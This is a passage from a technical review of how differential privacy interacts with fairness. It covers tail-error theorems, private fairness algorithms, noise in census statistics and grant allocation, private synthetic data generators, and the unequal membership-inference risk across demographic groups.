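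Their first theorem covers any private training method with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that makes no mistakes on subpopulations with two or more records. It shows that in some populations the overall error rate is at most 2.5%, but the error rate in the tail is at least 50 percentage points higher.

The proof counts the subpopulations that appear once or never. With enough data, every common subpopulation appears at least twice, so all the errors are in the tail. If a rare subpopulation never appears, the method must guess its label. If it appears once, only one record shows its label, and privacy limits how much that record can affect the prediction. The theorem assumes that, before the data is seen, no label has more than a 10% chance of being correct. The method is then right on these subpopulations at most 0.1 × e^1.11 + 0.01, or 31%, of the time. If the tail contains 2% of people,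 the overall error rate is at most 2%, but the gap is at least 67 points.

This assumption requires at least ten possible labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to a choice between approval and refusal. Sanyal and colleagues describe the method as worse than random chance on the tail, but with ten labels a random guess is wrong 90% of the time. Their proof also allows the tail to contain up to 26% of people, which is impossible because getting more than half of those predictions wrong would make the overall error rate at least 13%. The theorem still holds with a smaller tail, as in the 2% example.

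A bigger limitation of the proof is that privacy causes little of the harm. The proof uses ten rare subpopulations for every record in the dataset, so at least 97% of these subpopulations never appear in the data, and a method without privacy would also have to guess their labels.

Privacy matters more when rare subpopulations have several records each. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes. If a subpopulation has s records, reversing its outcome changes s records, so pure differential privacy limits accuracy on that subpopulation to

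e^(sε) / (e^(sε) + 1).

This is the formula for truthful answers under randomised response, with sε in place of ε. The table shows the highest possible average accuracy on rare subpopulations, taking into account that some have more records than others by chance.

| Average records per subpopulation | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 69.2% | 52.5% |
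| 5 | 99.7% | 96.6% | 62.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

In the first row, which matches the published proof, privacy causes a loss of about 1 point. The loss is greatest when a subpopulation has enough records for an ordinary model to learn from but too few for a private one.

Sanyal and colleagues proved a more general theorem about this effect. It implies that, at ε = 0.1 and a small δ, a private method misclassifies a subpopulation with fewer than six records more than one-sixth of the time if the two outcomes are equally likely. For decisions of this kind, the theorem cannot prove a gap of more than about 17 percentage points.

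### Fairness through inaccuracy

Sanyal and colleagues also argue that a developer can restore fairness by giving up accuracy. They describe a simple private method that reverses some outcomes at random and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. Suppose there are 100,000 records, with eight common subpopulations that each contain 10% of people and 100,000 rare ones that share the other 20%.

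At ε = 0.1, the method reverses 47.5% of outcomes. A common subpopulation has about 10,000 records, of which roughly 5,250 keep the true outcome, so the vote is almost never wrong. A rare one has 0.2 records on average, and accuracy in the tail is just over 50%. The gap between the tail's error rate and the overall rate is about 40 percentage points, compared with 33 without privacy. At ε = 0.0001, the vote is little better than chance even for common subpopulations, so the gap almost disappears.

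The formal theorem about this trade-off is weak. With the same numbers, it requires an ε of about 0.00008, and even then it proves only that the gap is at most 67 points.

The experiments are more persuasive. The gap widened and then narrowed as privacy became stronger, both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on the LSAC data. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on other data. The LSAC test used random forests, so the pattern isn't limited to neural networks.

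A test on CelebA adds to the evidence that a subpopulation's size alone doesn't determine how much private training harms it. Sanyal and colleagues divided the photographs into subpopulations using 11 attributes, and privately trained models were much less accurate on the rare ones. They then used 11 different attributes, which produced subpopulations similar in size to the first set, and the rare ones did not show the same loss of accuracy.

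### Why the effect of privacy can shrink

With a fixed set of groups and a simple model, more data reduces the effect of privacy on fairness. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, compared a private model with the best ordinary model trained on the same records. With high probability, the difference in any group's fairness is at most

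C × χ × √p / (n × ε),

where n is the number of records and p is the number of parameters in the model. C collects several constants, and χ measures how easily a small change in the model alters its predictions. The bound covers statistical disparity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and differences in accuracy. For each one, it compares a group with the whole population.

The size of χ depends on confidence margins. A person's margin is the difference between the model's score for the correct answer and its highest score for any other answer. Suppose privacy noise changes every margin by less than 0.1. Then only people with margins between −0.1 and 0.1 can get a different prediction. If that describes 2% of one group and 10% of another, the gap in their approval rates can change by at most 12 percentage points. With ten times as many records, the noise might change margins by only 0.01,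 and far fewer people would have margins small enough for their predictions to change.

Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for logistic regression at ε = 1. They used a large set of US Census survey records and the descriptive attributes in CelebA, such as hair colour, but not its photographs. The table shows the bound in percentage points, and the change stays within it with 99% probability.

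| Dataset | Training records | Equal opportunity | Statistical disparity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 182,339 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Census survey | 1,498,050 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

They also trained 100 private models at each setting, and the actual changes were smaller than the bound. At ε = 1, the bound was informative only with about 100,000 records or more.

The bound limits how much the private model's fairness gap can differ from the ordinary model's, but it doesn't show that either model is fair. If the ordinary model has a 30-point gap and the bound is 10 points, the private model's gap could be anywhere from 20 to 40 points. If the ordinary model fails a small group, a private model close to it will fail that group too. Because the bound applies in both directions, a company could give an auditor a differentially private version of a confidential model, and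 the auditor could draw conclusions about the original.

The proof applies to models with a single best solution, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. It doesn't cover the neural networks in which DP-SGD caused the largest losses. The penalty in the experiment was fairly strong, which helps keep the two models close but can make both less accurate.

### Growing groups and long tails

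The results of Mangold and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues are compatible because they apply to datasets that grow in different ways. If a lender doubles its records and women remain 30% of applicants, the number of women doubles. In a long-tailed dataset, new records add new rare subpopulations rather than enlarging the existing ones.

Suppose a logistic regression model gives each subpopulation its own score and approves its members if the score is positive. Everyone in two of the subpopulations would repay. One always contains 10% of the records, and the other always contains five records. The table uses Mangold and colleagues' formula for the noise, with ε = 1, δ = 10^(−10) and the penalty strength from their experiment.

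| Total records | Score for the 10% group | Score for the five-record group | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.049 | 0.000025 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.049 | 0.0000025 | 0.000014 |

More data makes the noise negligible for the 10% group. For the five-record group, the score shrinks as fast as the noise, so the private model makes the right decision only about 57% of the time at either dataset size. This group's tiny margin makes χ very large, so the bound allows a large change.

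A real dataset can contain both large and very small groups. Women may be 30% of a lender's applicants, while women of a particular age and occupation in a particular district may account for only five records. A private model can be fair to women on average and still be unreliable for many small subgroups like this one.

### Algorithms that enforce privacy and fairness

A developer can also control fairness directly instead of relying on the ordinary model to be fair. Jagielski and colleagues' simpler algorithm first trains a classifier without group labels, then counts how many people in each group the classifier approved or refused, split by true outcome. It adds noise to these counts and uses the noisy counts to calculate how often to change each group's predictions so that error rates become nearly equal.

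The guarantee depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as minority applicants who defaulted. For two groups at ε = 1, it holds with 95% probability:

| People in the smallest combination | Largest excess over the target gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 51 points |

Overall accuracy depends on the total number of people instead. With 100,000 records, adding privacy to the procedure raises the error rate by at most 0.24 points. The accuracy guarantee can therefore be strong while the fairness guarantee for a small group is almost worthless.

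This algorithm needs each applicant's group label when it makes a decision, which the law may forbid. Jagielski and colleagues' other algorithm uses group labels only during training. It alternates between finding an accurate classifier and increasing the penalty for whichever unfairness remains, with noise added in both steps. Raising the cap on the penalty, called B, tightens the fairness guarantee but loosens the accuracy guarantee. Without privacy, extra rounds of training can make up for this, but in private training every extra round requires more noise.

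The second algorithm also needs more data. If the smallest combination's share of the records halves, the second algorithm needs four times as many records for the same guarantee, while the simpler one needs twice as many. In a test of predicting which of about 2,000 American communities had high rates of violent crime, only the simpler algorithm worked well at meaningful levels of privacy.

Both algorithms were designed mainly to protect group labels, whereas Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's method protects the whole record. It starts with a privately trained classifier, measures each group's approval rate with added noise, and then changes some decisions at random. The hypothetical lender from the start of this report approves 60% of applicants from North and 40% from South. The method would reverse one in six of North's approvals and one in six of South's refusals, so that both groups end up at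 50%.

No method can equalise approval rates by changing fewer decisions, if the changes are counted as a share of each group. But this method picks whose decisions to change at random, so among the North applicants the model approved, a strong one is as likely to lose the loan as a weak one. Equal approval rates don't require accurate predictions, so this kind of fairness is possible even for people about whom a private model has learned almost nothing.

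*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) avoids the lottery by adjusting the score that each group needs. The method first trains a private classifier, then uses separate records to find adjustments that bring statistical disparity close to a target. These records need features and group labels but no outcomes, so a lender could use records of applicants whose loans are still running. On average, the disparity exceeds the target by no more than a constant times log(N)/√N, where N is the number of records in the second set and the constant depends on the smallest group's share. This rate is nearly the best known without privacy.

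On the Adult data at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, the method made fewer errors than earlier private methods at similar levels of statistical disparity, and came close to its non-private version. However, the privacy calculation may understate ε for the smaller group, because the published formula appears to use the same sampling probability for everyone. The method draws equally often from both groups, so each member of a group with 10% of the records is drawn five times as often as under ordinary sampling.

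Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, also adjust the cut-off for each group. Reducing disparity with the fewest errors requires a larger adjustment for the smaller group. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of applicants, raising the larger group's cut-off from 50% to 53% means lowering the smaller group's from 50% to about 38%.

When one organisation holds all the data, the disparity exceeds the target by roughly

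1/√N + 1/(N × ε),

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.0001. Ordinary sampling error therefore matters far more than privacy, provided that both groups are large. Xue and Yu assume that each group's share stays above a fixed minimum. The noise in their algorithm depends on the number of people in the smaller group among the records used to set the cut-offs. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in the measured disparity is typically about 1 point if that group has 1,000 people, 10 points if it has 100, and 97 points if it has 10.

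Xue and Yu also cover federated data, where several organisations, such as hospitals, keep their own records. Each hospital sends a central server only noisy counts of the patients in each group and score range, and the server combines these counts to choose the cut-offs. The guarantee is weaker than for a single organisation because each hospital adds its own noise and the ranges are less precise than individual scores.

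## What happens when private statistics or synthetic data are released?

Instead of training a classifier, an organisation may publish noisy counts, or artificial records that imitate real ones. The noise then affects every decision people base on the data. It makes the figures for small groups less reliable and sometimes makes those groups look larger than they are, which can bring them extra money. But apart from randomised group labels, which are also a form of released data, there is little evidence that the noise itself helps unprivileged groups.

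### Equal noise, unequal errors

A common way to protect a count is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks sharply at zero. If each person appears in only one count, the average size of the noise is 1/ε.

Suppose an agency publishes the number of children in poverty in two school districts at ε = 0.1. The average error is 10 children in each district. That is 20% of the count in a district with 50 children in poverty, but 0.2% in a district with 5,000.

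In *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021) prove that this noise gives nobody an advantage on average if payments are a linear function of the counts. At $500 per child, for example, both districts would receive the right amount on average over many releases. However, this definition of fairness does not account for how much the payments vary. In any single year, the smaller district could easily gain or lose a fifth of its grant.

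### Decisions that depend on a threshold

Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, simulated how noise would affect help for voters who speak minority languages. American law requires a jurisdiction, such as a county, to provide voting materials in a language if it passes two tests:

1. The language's speakers with limited English make up more than 5% of the relevant voting-age citizens, or number more than 10,000.
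2. Their illiteracy rate is above the national average.

This rule is a classifier because it sorts jurisdictions into "covered" and "not covered". Lawmakers wrote it instead of training it on data like an ordinary classifier, but noise can still make it misclassify jurisdictions.

Noise is more likely to push a small jurisdiction below the threshold than a large one with the same percentage. Suppose 60 of 1,000 citizens in one county have limited English, and 6,000 of 100,000 in another. Both counties are at 6%, but the smaller one is 10 people above the 5% threshold and the larger one is 1,000 above it. If the agency adds noise only to the number with limited English, at ε = 0.1, the smaller county falls below the threshold 18% of the time and the larger one almost never does.

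Pujol and colleagues used real figures for 5,180 jurisdictions, of which 175 qualified for help in Spanish.

| ε | Qualifying jurisdictions that the rule classified correctly more than 95% of the time | Lowest rate of correct classification |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Above 95% |
| 1 | 92% | About 55% |
| 0.1 | 74% | About 37% |
| 0.01 | 33% | About 37% |

At ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with over 4 million people, always kept its coverage, while Knox County in Texas, with fewer than 4,000, kept it only 63% of the time.

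When a jurisdiction must pass two tests to receive coverage, noise causes errors more often for jurisdictions that qualify than for those that don't. If noise independently reverses each test's result 20% of the time, a jurisdiction that should pass both tests loses coverage 36% of the time, while one that should fail both gains it only 4% of the time. Fioretto and colleagues prove this general pattern and show that it reverses when passing either test is enough.

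More accurate statistics don't always lead to fairer decisions. Pujol and colleagues also tested DAWA, which groups similar counts and smooths them. At ε = 0.01, its counts had 30% less error than those with ordinary Laplace noise. But some qualifying jurisdictions never received coverage, because DAWA had grouped them with others that did not qualify.

An agency can reduce wrongful refusals by covering any jurisdiction that has a reasonable chance of qualifying, given the noise. At ε = 1, this raised the lowest rate of correct classification from about 54% to 80%, but it also raised the number of jurisdictions that would have to provide materials unnecessarily from 334 to 870.

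### Why small counts drift upwards

Laplace noise can turn a small count negative. Agencies often replace negative counts with zero, but this removes only errors in one direction. Fioretto and colleagues show that the average published count becomes

x + (λ/2) × e^(−x/λ),

where x is the true count and λ is the average size of the noise. The table uses ε = 0.1, so λ is 10.

| True count | Average error before correction | Average count after replacing negatives with zero |
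|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.0 |
| 5 | 200% | 8.0 |
| 20 | 50% | 20.7 |
| 50 | 20% | 50.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 5,000 |

This bias can move money from large districts to small ones. Suppose a government divides $1 million between one district with 8,000 eligible children and 400 districts with 5 each. The large district should receive $800,000 and each small one $500. If the government used the average corrected counts, the large district would receive about $713,000 and each small one about $716.

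Pujol and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated Title I grants, which the US government gives to school districts based on how many disadvantaged children they have. They report that Michigan's smallest districts received about 10 times their proper share at ε = 0.1 and 500 times at ε = 0.001. These figures look too high. The smallest Michigan district in their data had 8 eligible children, so the formula implies that its count would be about 1.3 times too high at ε = 0.1 and 63 times at ε = 0.001. The direction of the bias is right, however, and the largest districts lost half of their funding at ε = 0.001.

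An ε of 0.001 is very strict, but an agency has to divide its total privacy budget among everything it publishes, so the share for any one statistic can be small.

The extra money does not necessarily go to disadvantaged people. Small districts gain whether they are rich or poor, and the large districts that lose money have the most eligible children. For a 95% probability that no district loses money, the government would have to increase the total budget by about 8% at ε = 0.1, and to nearly six times its original size at ε = 0.001.

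Pujol and colleagues also found a case where noise can make an allocation fairer on average. They simulated dividing the 543 seats in the lower house of India's parliament among 35 states and territories. A state entitled to 2.4 seats always gets 2 under ordinary rounding. With noise it sometimes gets 3, so its average can be closer to 2.4. But a parliament has only one allocation at a time, and more noise widened the gap between the most and least favoured states in a single allocation.

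### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with a differentially private system called TopDown. The system adds noise to counts for areas ranging from the whole country down to individual blocks. It then adjusts the results so that every count is a non-negative whole number and the counts for small areas add up to those for larger ones. TopDown replaced swapping, in which the Bureau exchanged the records of similar households in different places.

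The Bureau also ran TopDown on the 2010 census and released the results as demonstration data so that researchers could test the system. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) used two of these runs, one with the same settings as the final 2020 system. It therefore tested the final method on 2010 data, but did not test the published 2020 counts.

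For one run, the Bureau had released the noisy counts from before the adjustments. These counts are correct on average, so comparing them with the adjusted counts shows whether the adjustments introduce bias on average. Kenny and colleagues found almost no average bias in the counts of racial groups, and the errors were about as large as those from swapping. However, errors were substantially larger for Hispanic and multiracial populations, and they could be large compared with the total population of a small area. Local biases can also cancel out in an average over thousands of areas.

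*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reported a bias against racially mixed areas, and suggested that the Census Bureau caused it by aiming for accurate counts of the largest racial group in each area. But that study used demonstration data from before the Bureau released the 2020 redistricting figures. Kenny and colleagues later found little average bias in areas with different levels of racial diversity.

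According to *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022), researchers could infer people's race from their surnames and locations as accurately after the Census Bureau added noise to its data as before. The Bureau had adopted the new system mainly to protect information about race.

If a statistical agency can't add noise to a small group's count, it may not publish the count at all. Wang's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (June 2026) reported that a new government order banned the Census Bureau from using noise to protect privacy. Census officials have since conceded that the ban will make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity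 Data* (2026) warns of losses in the figures people need to compare how groups fare.

### How private synthetic data work

Differentially private synthetic data keep their guarantee when other people analyse the artificial records or train classifiers on them.

Marginal-based generators work from tables of counts:

1. Count how often combinations of a few attributes occur, such as each combination of sex and race. Each table of counts is called a marginal.
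2. Add noise to the counts.
3. Find a probability distribution for all the attributes together that fits the noisy tables.
4. Draw artificial people from that distribution.

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, give a small example of a marginal before and after this process. They suggest that auditors could use synthetic data to check a system for bias and then delete the real records.

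| Group | Real records | Synthetic records | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 24 | 22 | −8% |
| White women | 33 | 35 | +6% |
| Black men | 13 | 10 | −23% |
| Black women | 47 | 46 | −2% |

The counts change by only 1 to 3 people, but the smallest group loses nearly a quarter of its records. An auditor would therefore have the least reliable evidence about black men.

Neural generators often use two competing networks. The generator produces artificial records, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce records that the discriminator classifies as real. It has no direct access to the real data, so privacy noise is needed only when training the discriminator.

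### Who grows and who shrinks

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, showed that the choice of generator can determine whether a small group grows or shrinks. They compared three:

- PrivBayes is marginal-based and replaces negative noisy counts with zero. As ε fell, it made group sizes more equal, which they call a "Robin Hood" effect.
- PATE-GAN divides the real data among several discriminators and adds noise to their votes on whether a record looks real. It usually made large groups even larger, which they call a "Matthew" effect.
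- DP-WGAN trains its discriminator with DP-SGD. It preserved the proportions of two groups fairly well when ε was above 0.1, but had mixed results with larger numbers of groups.

PATE-GAN may do poorly on small groups because each discriminator trains on very few of their records. If 1,000 records include 20 from the group and are split among 10 discriminators, each trains on about two of the 20. In tests on Texas hospital records, PATE-GAN produced almost no records for the minority sex when it made up less than 25% of the data. But noise can't be the only cause, because even without privacy, PATE-GAN produced no handwritten 8s when that digit was rare.

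Ganev and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real data. Accuracy generally fell more, or varied more, for the smaller group, whether the generator had increased or reduced that group's share.

A hypothetical table with 100 possible combinations of features for each group illustrates why extra records may not help. A small group has 50 people, with 10 in each of five combinations, and a large group has 5,000, with 1,000 in each of the same five. The generator adds noise at ε = 0.1 and replaces negative counts with zero.

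| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 50 | 5,000 |
| Average synthetic records | 534 | 5,475 |
| Records with combinations that nobody in the group has | 89% | 9% |

The small group's share of the data rises from 1% to 9%, but most of its records are false. PrivBayes uses smaller tables to limit this problem, but it corrects negative counts in the same way.

At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN also created a false link between sex and outcome. Ganev and colleagues had prepared the real data so that both sexes had equal rates of each outcome, but the rates differed in the synthetic records. A classifier trained on such records could learn to favour one sex even though sex and outcome were unrelated in the real data. However, at ε below 10, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's records were more accurate for both sexes than private classifiers trained directly on the real data.

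### Census records without much noise

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* tests how much of the harm comes from privacy. It uses nearly 490,000 US census survey records from five states, with about ten times as many white people as black people. The results below are for AIM, a leading marginal-based generator, and show the average percentage of records that would have to change for the synthetic data to match the real data on any two attributes.

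| Method | Privacy | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | ε = 1 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| One model for everyone | ε = 10 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| One model for everyone | None | 3.2% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Separate model for each group | ε = 1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| Separate model for each group | ε = 10 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
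| Separate model for each group | None | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Even without privacy, a single model produced data that were about three to four times as inaccurate for black people, so noise is not the main cause of that gap. A single model tends to learn the majority's patterns. Training a separate model for each group largely fixes this when privacy is weak, but it helps much less at ε = 1, because each model must learn from fewer people with the same amount of noise.

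Synthetic data that matches real data more closely doesn't always produce better classifiers. At ε = 1, separate models made the synthetic data slightly more accurate for all four groups, but income classifiers trained on that data became worse for black people. The loss of AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks people) relative to training on real data rose from 2.0 to 2.6 points for black men and from 1.9 to 2.7 for black women, but only from 1.2 to 1.4 for white men.

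### Faces of different groups

In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) studied differentially private generators of face images. They trained a generator on 100,000 computer-drawn faces, then adapted it with differential privacy to two collections of photographs. CelebA labels 40 attributes, such as smiling, and FairFace labels race, gender and age. They kept the real proportions of each label in the generated images, so any harm came from poorer images rather than from a change in group sizes.

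They trained classifiers on the generated images and tested them on real photographs. A negative correlation in the table means that rarer groups lost more.

| Collection | Privacy | Average AUC | Correlation between a group's share and its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | None | 0.87 | – |
| FairFace | ε = 10 | 0.60 | −0.73 |
| FairFace | ε = 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | None | 0.89 | – |
| CelebA | ε = 10 | 0.79 | −0.08 |
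| CelebA | ε = 1 | 0.55 | −0.11 |

Rarity was strongly related to harm only on FairFace at ε = 10. The weak correlation on CelebA at the same ε is good evidence that other factors also affect harm, and some rare attributes there held up comparatively well. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise more easily obscures features in a small part of the face, such as glasses. The results at ε = 1 are less informative because the classifiers performed close to chance.

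They also point out that two common FairFace groups, Latino-Hispanic people and people in their twenties, lost more than 20% of their AUC. But the average loss on FairFace was about 32%, so these groups' losses may not be unusually large.

### Fairness methods applied to synthetic data

An organisation can try to correct the unfairness after the release. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on private synthetic data from AIM, with and without standard fairness methods. They used four datasets, three types of classifier and 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20, and repeated each test 20 times.

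| Gap between groups | Average change from adding a fairness method | Share of comparisons in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −11.9 points | 73% |
| Statistical disparity | −8.8 points | 74% |
| Accuracy gap | +2.0 points | 40% |

These are the clearest improvements in favourable decisions from released data, but they come from the fairness methods, not the noise. The results also don't show how many people in the unprivileged group gained. As with randomised group labels, more equal decisions often came with less equal accuracy.

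The most reliable methods changed a classifier's predictions after training. One of them, reject option classification, acts only on uncertain cases, giving the favourable prediction to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to the other group. Methods that change the training data or the training process have to learn their corrections from noisy records, which may explain why they did less well.

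In the main experiment, the researchers adjusted the predictions using real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. When they repeated the test with privately generated records, the same methods gave the best results.

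## Which groups gain the most protection from privacy?

Groups whose records are easiest to detect in a trained model can gain the most from differential privacy. These groups are often small or hard to predict, and such groups also tend to lose accuracy under private training. Even when differential privacy reduces their risk of detection more than other groups', their remaining risk can still be the highest.

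### Why rare records stand out

A model learns about common kinds of people from thousands of similar records, so removing one record changes almost nothing. It may learn about a rare kind of person from only a few records, so each one can have a larger effect. Suppose a model's score for a group is the average outcome in the group's training records. Adding one person to a group of 9 can move the score by up to 10 percentage points, while adding one to a group of 999 can move it by at most 0.1 points.

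*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* derives a similar rule for more realistic classifiers. A person's record affects the model's score for that person by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the person's group. The derivation assumes the model learns about each group more or less separately. If a small group follows the same patterns as everyone else, its members may be no easier to detect than members of larger groups.

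Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give two possible causes besides group size. A group's data may vary more, or its task may be more complex. A model that can't find a general pattern may memorise individual answers instead.

A model can recognise members of a group without making their records easier to detect. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained classifiers on chest X-rays without differential privacy. How clearly the underlying image model represented a patient's age, sex or race was almost unrelated to how easily an attack could detect that patient's record. Erasing much of the demographic information left this risk unchanged, but it narrowed gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups.

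### How researchers measure exposure

A membership inference attack guesses whether a person's record was in the training data. Models usually have a lower loss on records they have already seen, so a simple attack answers "member" whenever the loss is below some threshold. Researchers then calculate

privacy risk = (share of members identified + share of non-members identified) / 2.

An attack that correctly identifies 80% of members and 60% of non-members gives a risk of 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Privacy for All* (2020) defined "vulnerability disparity" as the difference in attack success between demographic groups, and examined whether differential privacy reduces it.

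The measured risk depends on the attack. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, attacked the same model first with one threshold for everybody, then with a separate threshold for each combination of group and true outcome. On their artificial data, the measured risk for the smallest combination rose from 53% to 62%. An organisation that tests only with a single threshold could miss most of the risk to that group.

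Attackers may also try to infer a sensitive attribute rather than membership. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) shows that these attacks also work better on some groups, and that an attacker can seek out the most vulnerable ones. Existing defences often fail or widen the disparity, but a new defence called BCorr consistently narrowed it without harming the model's performance.

### When fairness rules increase the risk

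Chang and Shokri studied what happens to privacy when a developer forces a model to have equal error rates across groups. They used a "reductions" method, which repeatedly retrains a classifier while penalising unfairness. None of their models used differential privacy.

The artificial dataset had 2,500 records, and only about 50 belonged to the combination with the worst predictions. The fairness rule raised training accuracy for these people from 48% to 81%, but accuracy on new people like them rose only from 42% to 54%. The model had memorised many of their answers, and their privacy risk rose from 61% to 68%. One person's risk rose from 63% to 93%.

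In further tests, the risk was higher when this combination or its demographic group was smaller. The fairness rule also added more risk when the original model was more biased, because the rule then had a larger gap to close.

On real data, the risk for the worst-predicted combination rose by 2 to 11 percentage points in all five comparisons. The largest increase came from decision trees that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The accuracy figures below are for students who were not in the training data.

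| Students | Share of data | Accuracy before → after fairness rule | Privacy risk before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, failed | 2.7% | 10.8% → 11.8% | 71.1% → 81.8% |
| Non-white, failed | 2.3% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 72.6% → 74.5% |
| Non-white, passed | 13.5% | 92.2% → 94.0% | 54.1% → 55.5% |
| White, passed | 81.5% | 98.6% → 98.1% | 51.0% → 51.5% |

Chang and Shokri call the worst-predicted combination "unprivileged", but here it consists of white students. The rule equalised training accuracy at about 54% for white and non-white students who failed. For the white students who failed, accuracy on new cases rose by 1 point and risk rose by 11 points. Non-white students who failed were predicted less accurately and became more exposed.

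The table also shows that students who failed would gain the most from privacy. If private training reduced every group's risk to 50%, their risk would fall by more than 20 points from its level under the ordinary model, while the risk for White students who passed would fall by 1 point.

The evidence doesn't support Strobel and Shokri's general claim that group fairness has a "fundamental tradeoff" with privacy. When Chang and Shokri adjusted predictions after training, the risk for the smallest combination in the artificial data fell from 64% to 55%. That method achieved fairness mainly by making predictions worse for a better-served group, which didn't require memorising anyone. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* also found that the reductions method lowered the risk in random forests, although it did poorly with decision trees and neural networks.

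### What differential privacy did for each group

The same audit tested five fairness methods on six real datasets and an artificial one. It divided people into subgroups by demographic group and true outcome, as Chang and Shokri had. The smallest subgroups had the highest risk across datasets, attacks and fairness methods. As with the law students, the smallest subgroup is not always part of the disadvantaged demographic group.

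Differential privacy reduced nearly everyone's risk to within 2 percentage points of random guessing. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when private random forests replace ordinary ones without any fairness method.

| Dataset | Unprivileged, unfavourable outcome | Privileged, unfavourable outcome | Unprivileged, favourable outcome | Privileged, favourable outcome |
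|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −25.5 (still exposed) | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| MEPS medical survey | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |
| Bank marketing | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| Compas, by race | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |

"Still exposed" marks the one combination whose risk did not come within 2 points of 50%, which means its protection was the least complete. It was the smallest combination in the artificial data, with about 50 records, and it also lost the most accuracy when privacy was added.

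On the real datasets, by contrast, the private forests gave the "favourable" prediction less often, so accuracy fell in both demographic groups for people whose true label was "favourable". It fell more for the privileged group in two of the three datasets. In Compas, the sizes of the combinations suggest that the "favourable" label means re-arrest, in which case the private model missed more re-arrests.

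At ε = 3 and ε = 5, the audit reports a "compounded disadvantage" for the smallest Compas combination, which lost accuracy and usually remained outside the 2-point range. It reports that the other combinations stayed protected, but its results show that white defendants with the other outcome were also outside the range at ε = 3. They were within it at ε = 5, where privacy is weaker, so some of these differences may be chance variation around the 2-point cut-off.

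### One ε, unequal protection

A single ε sets the same limit on everyone's risk, but the actual risk can still differ between groups. Under pure differential privacy, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly no more often than randomised response gives a truthful answer at the same ε. At ε = 0.1, nobody's risk can exceed 52.5%, so the risks of two groups can differ by at most 2.5 points. At ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%, so they can differ by almost 50 points.

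DP-SGD calculates ε as though every gradient reached the clipping bound. In practice, people whose outcomes are easy to predict have smaller gradients and affect the model less. The privacy loss from a training step grows roughly with the square of the gradient's size, so a gradient at one-fifth of the bound adds about 1/25 as much privacy loss as one at the bound.

In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) used this fact to calculate an ε for each person, given the actual training run. Most people had a lower ε than the official figure, meaning stronger privacy. However, the groups that private models classified least accurately tended to have weaker guarantees. When models classified gender from photographs, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the race with the lowest accuracy than for the race with the highest.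 On CIFAR-10, the corresponding difference between classes was 44.2%.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured the inequality with attacks. They convert each person's risk into an attacker's advantage, 2 × (attack accuracy) − 1, which is zero for guessing. The average over a group is its privacy risk, and the parity gap is

Δ = highest group risk − lowest group risk.

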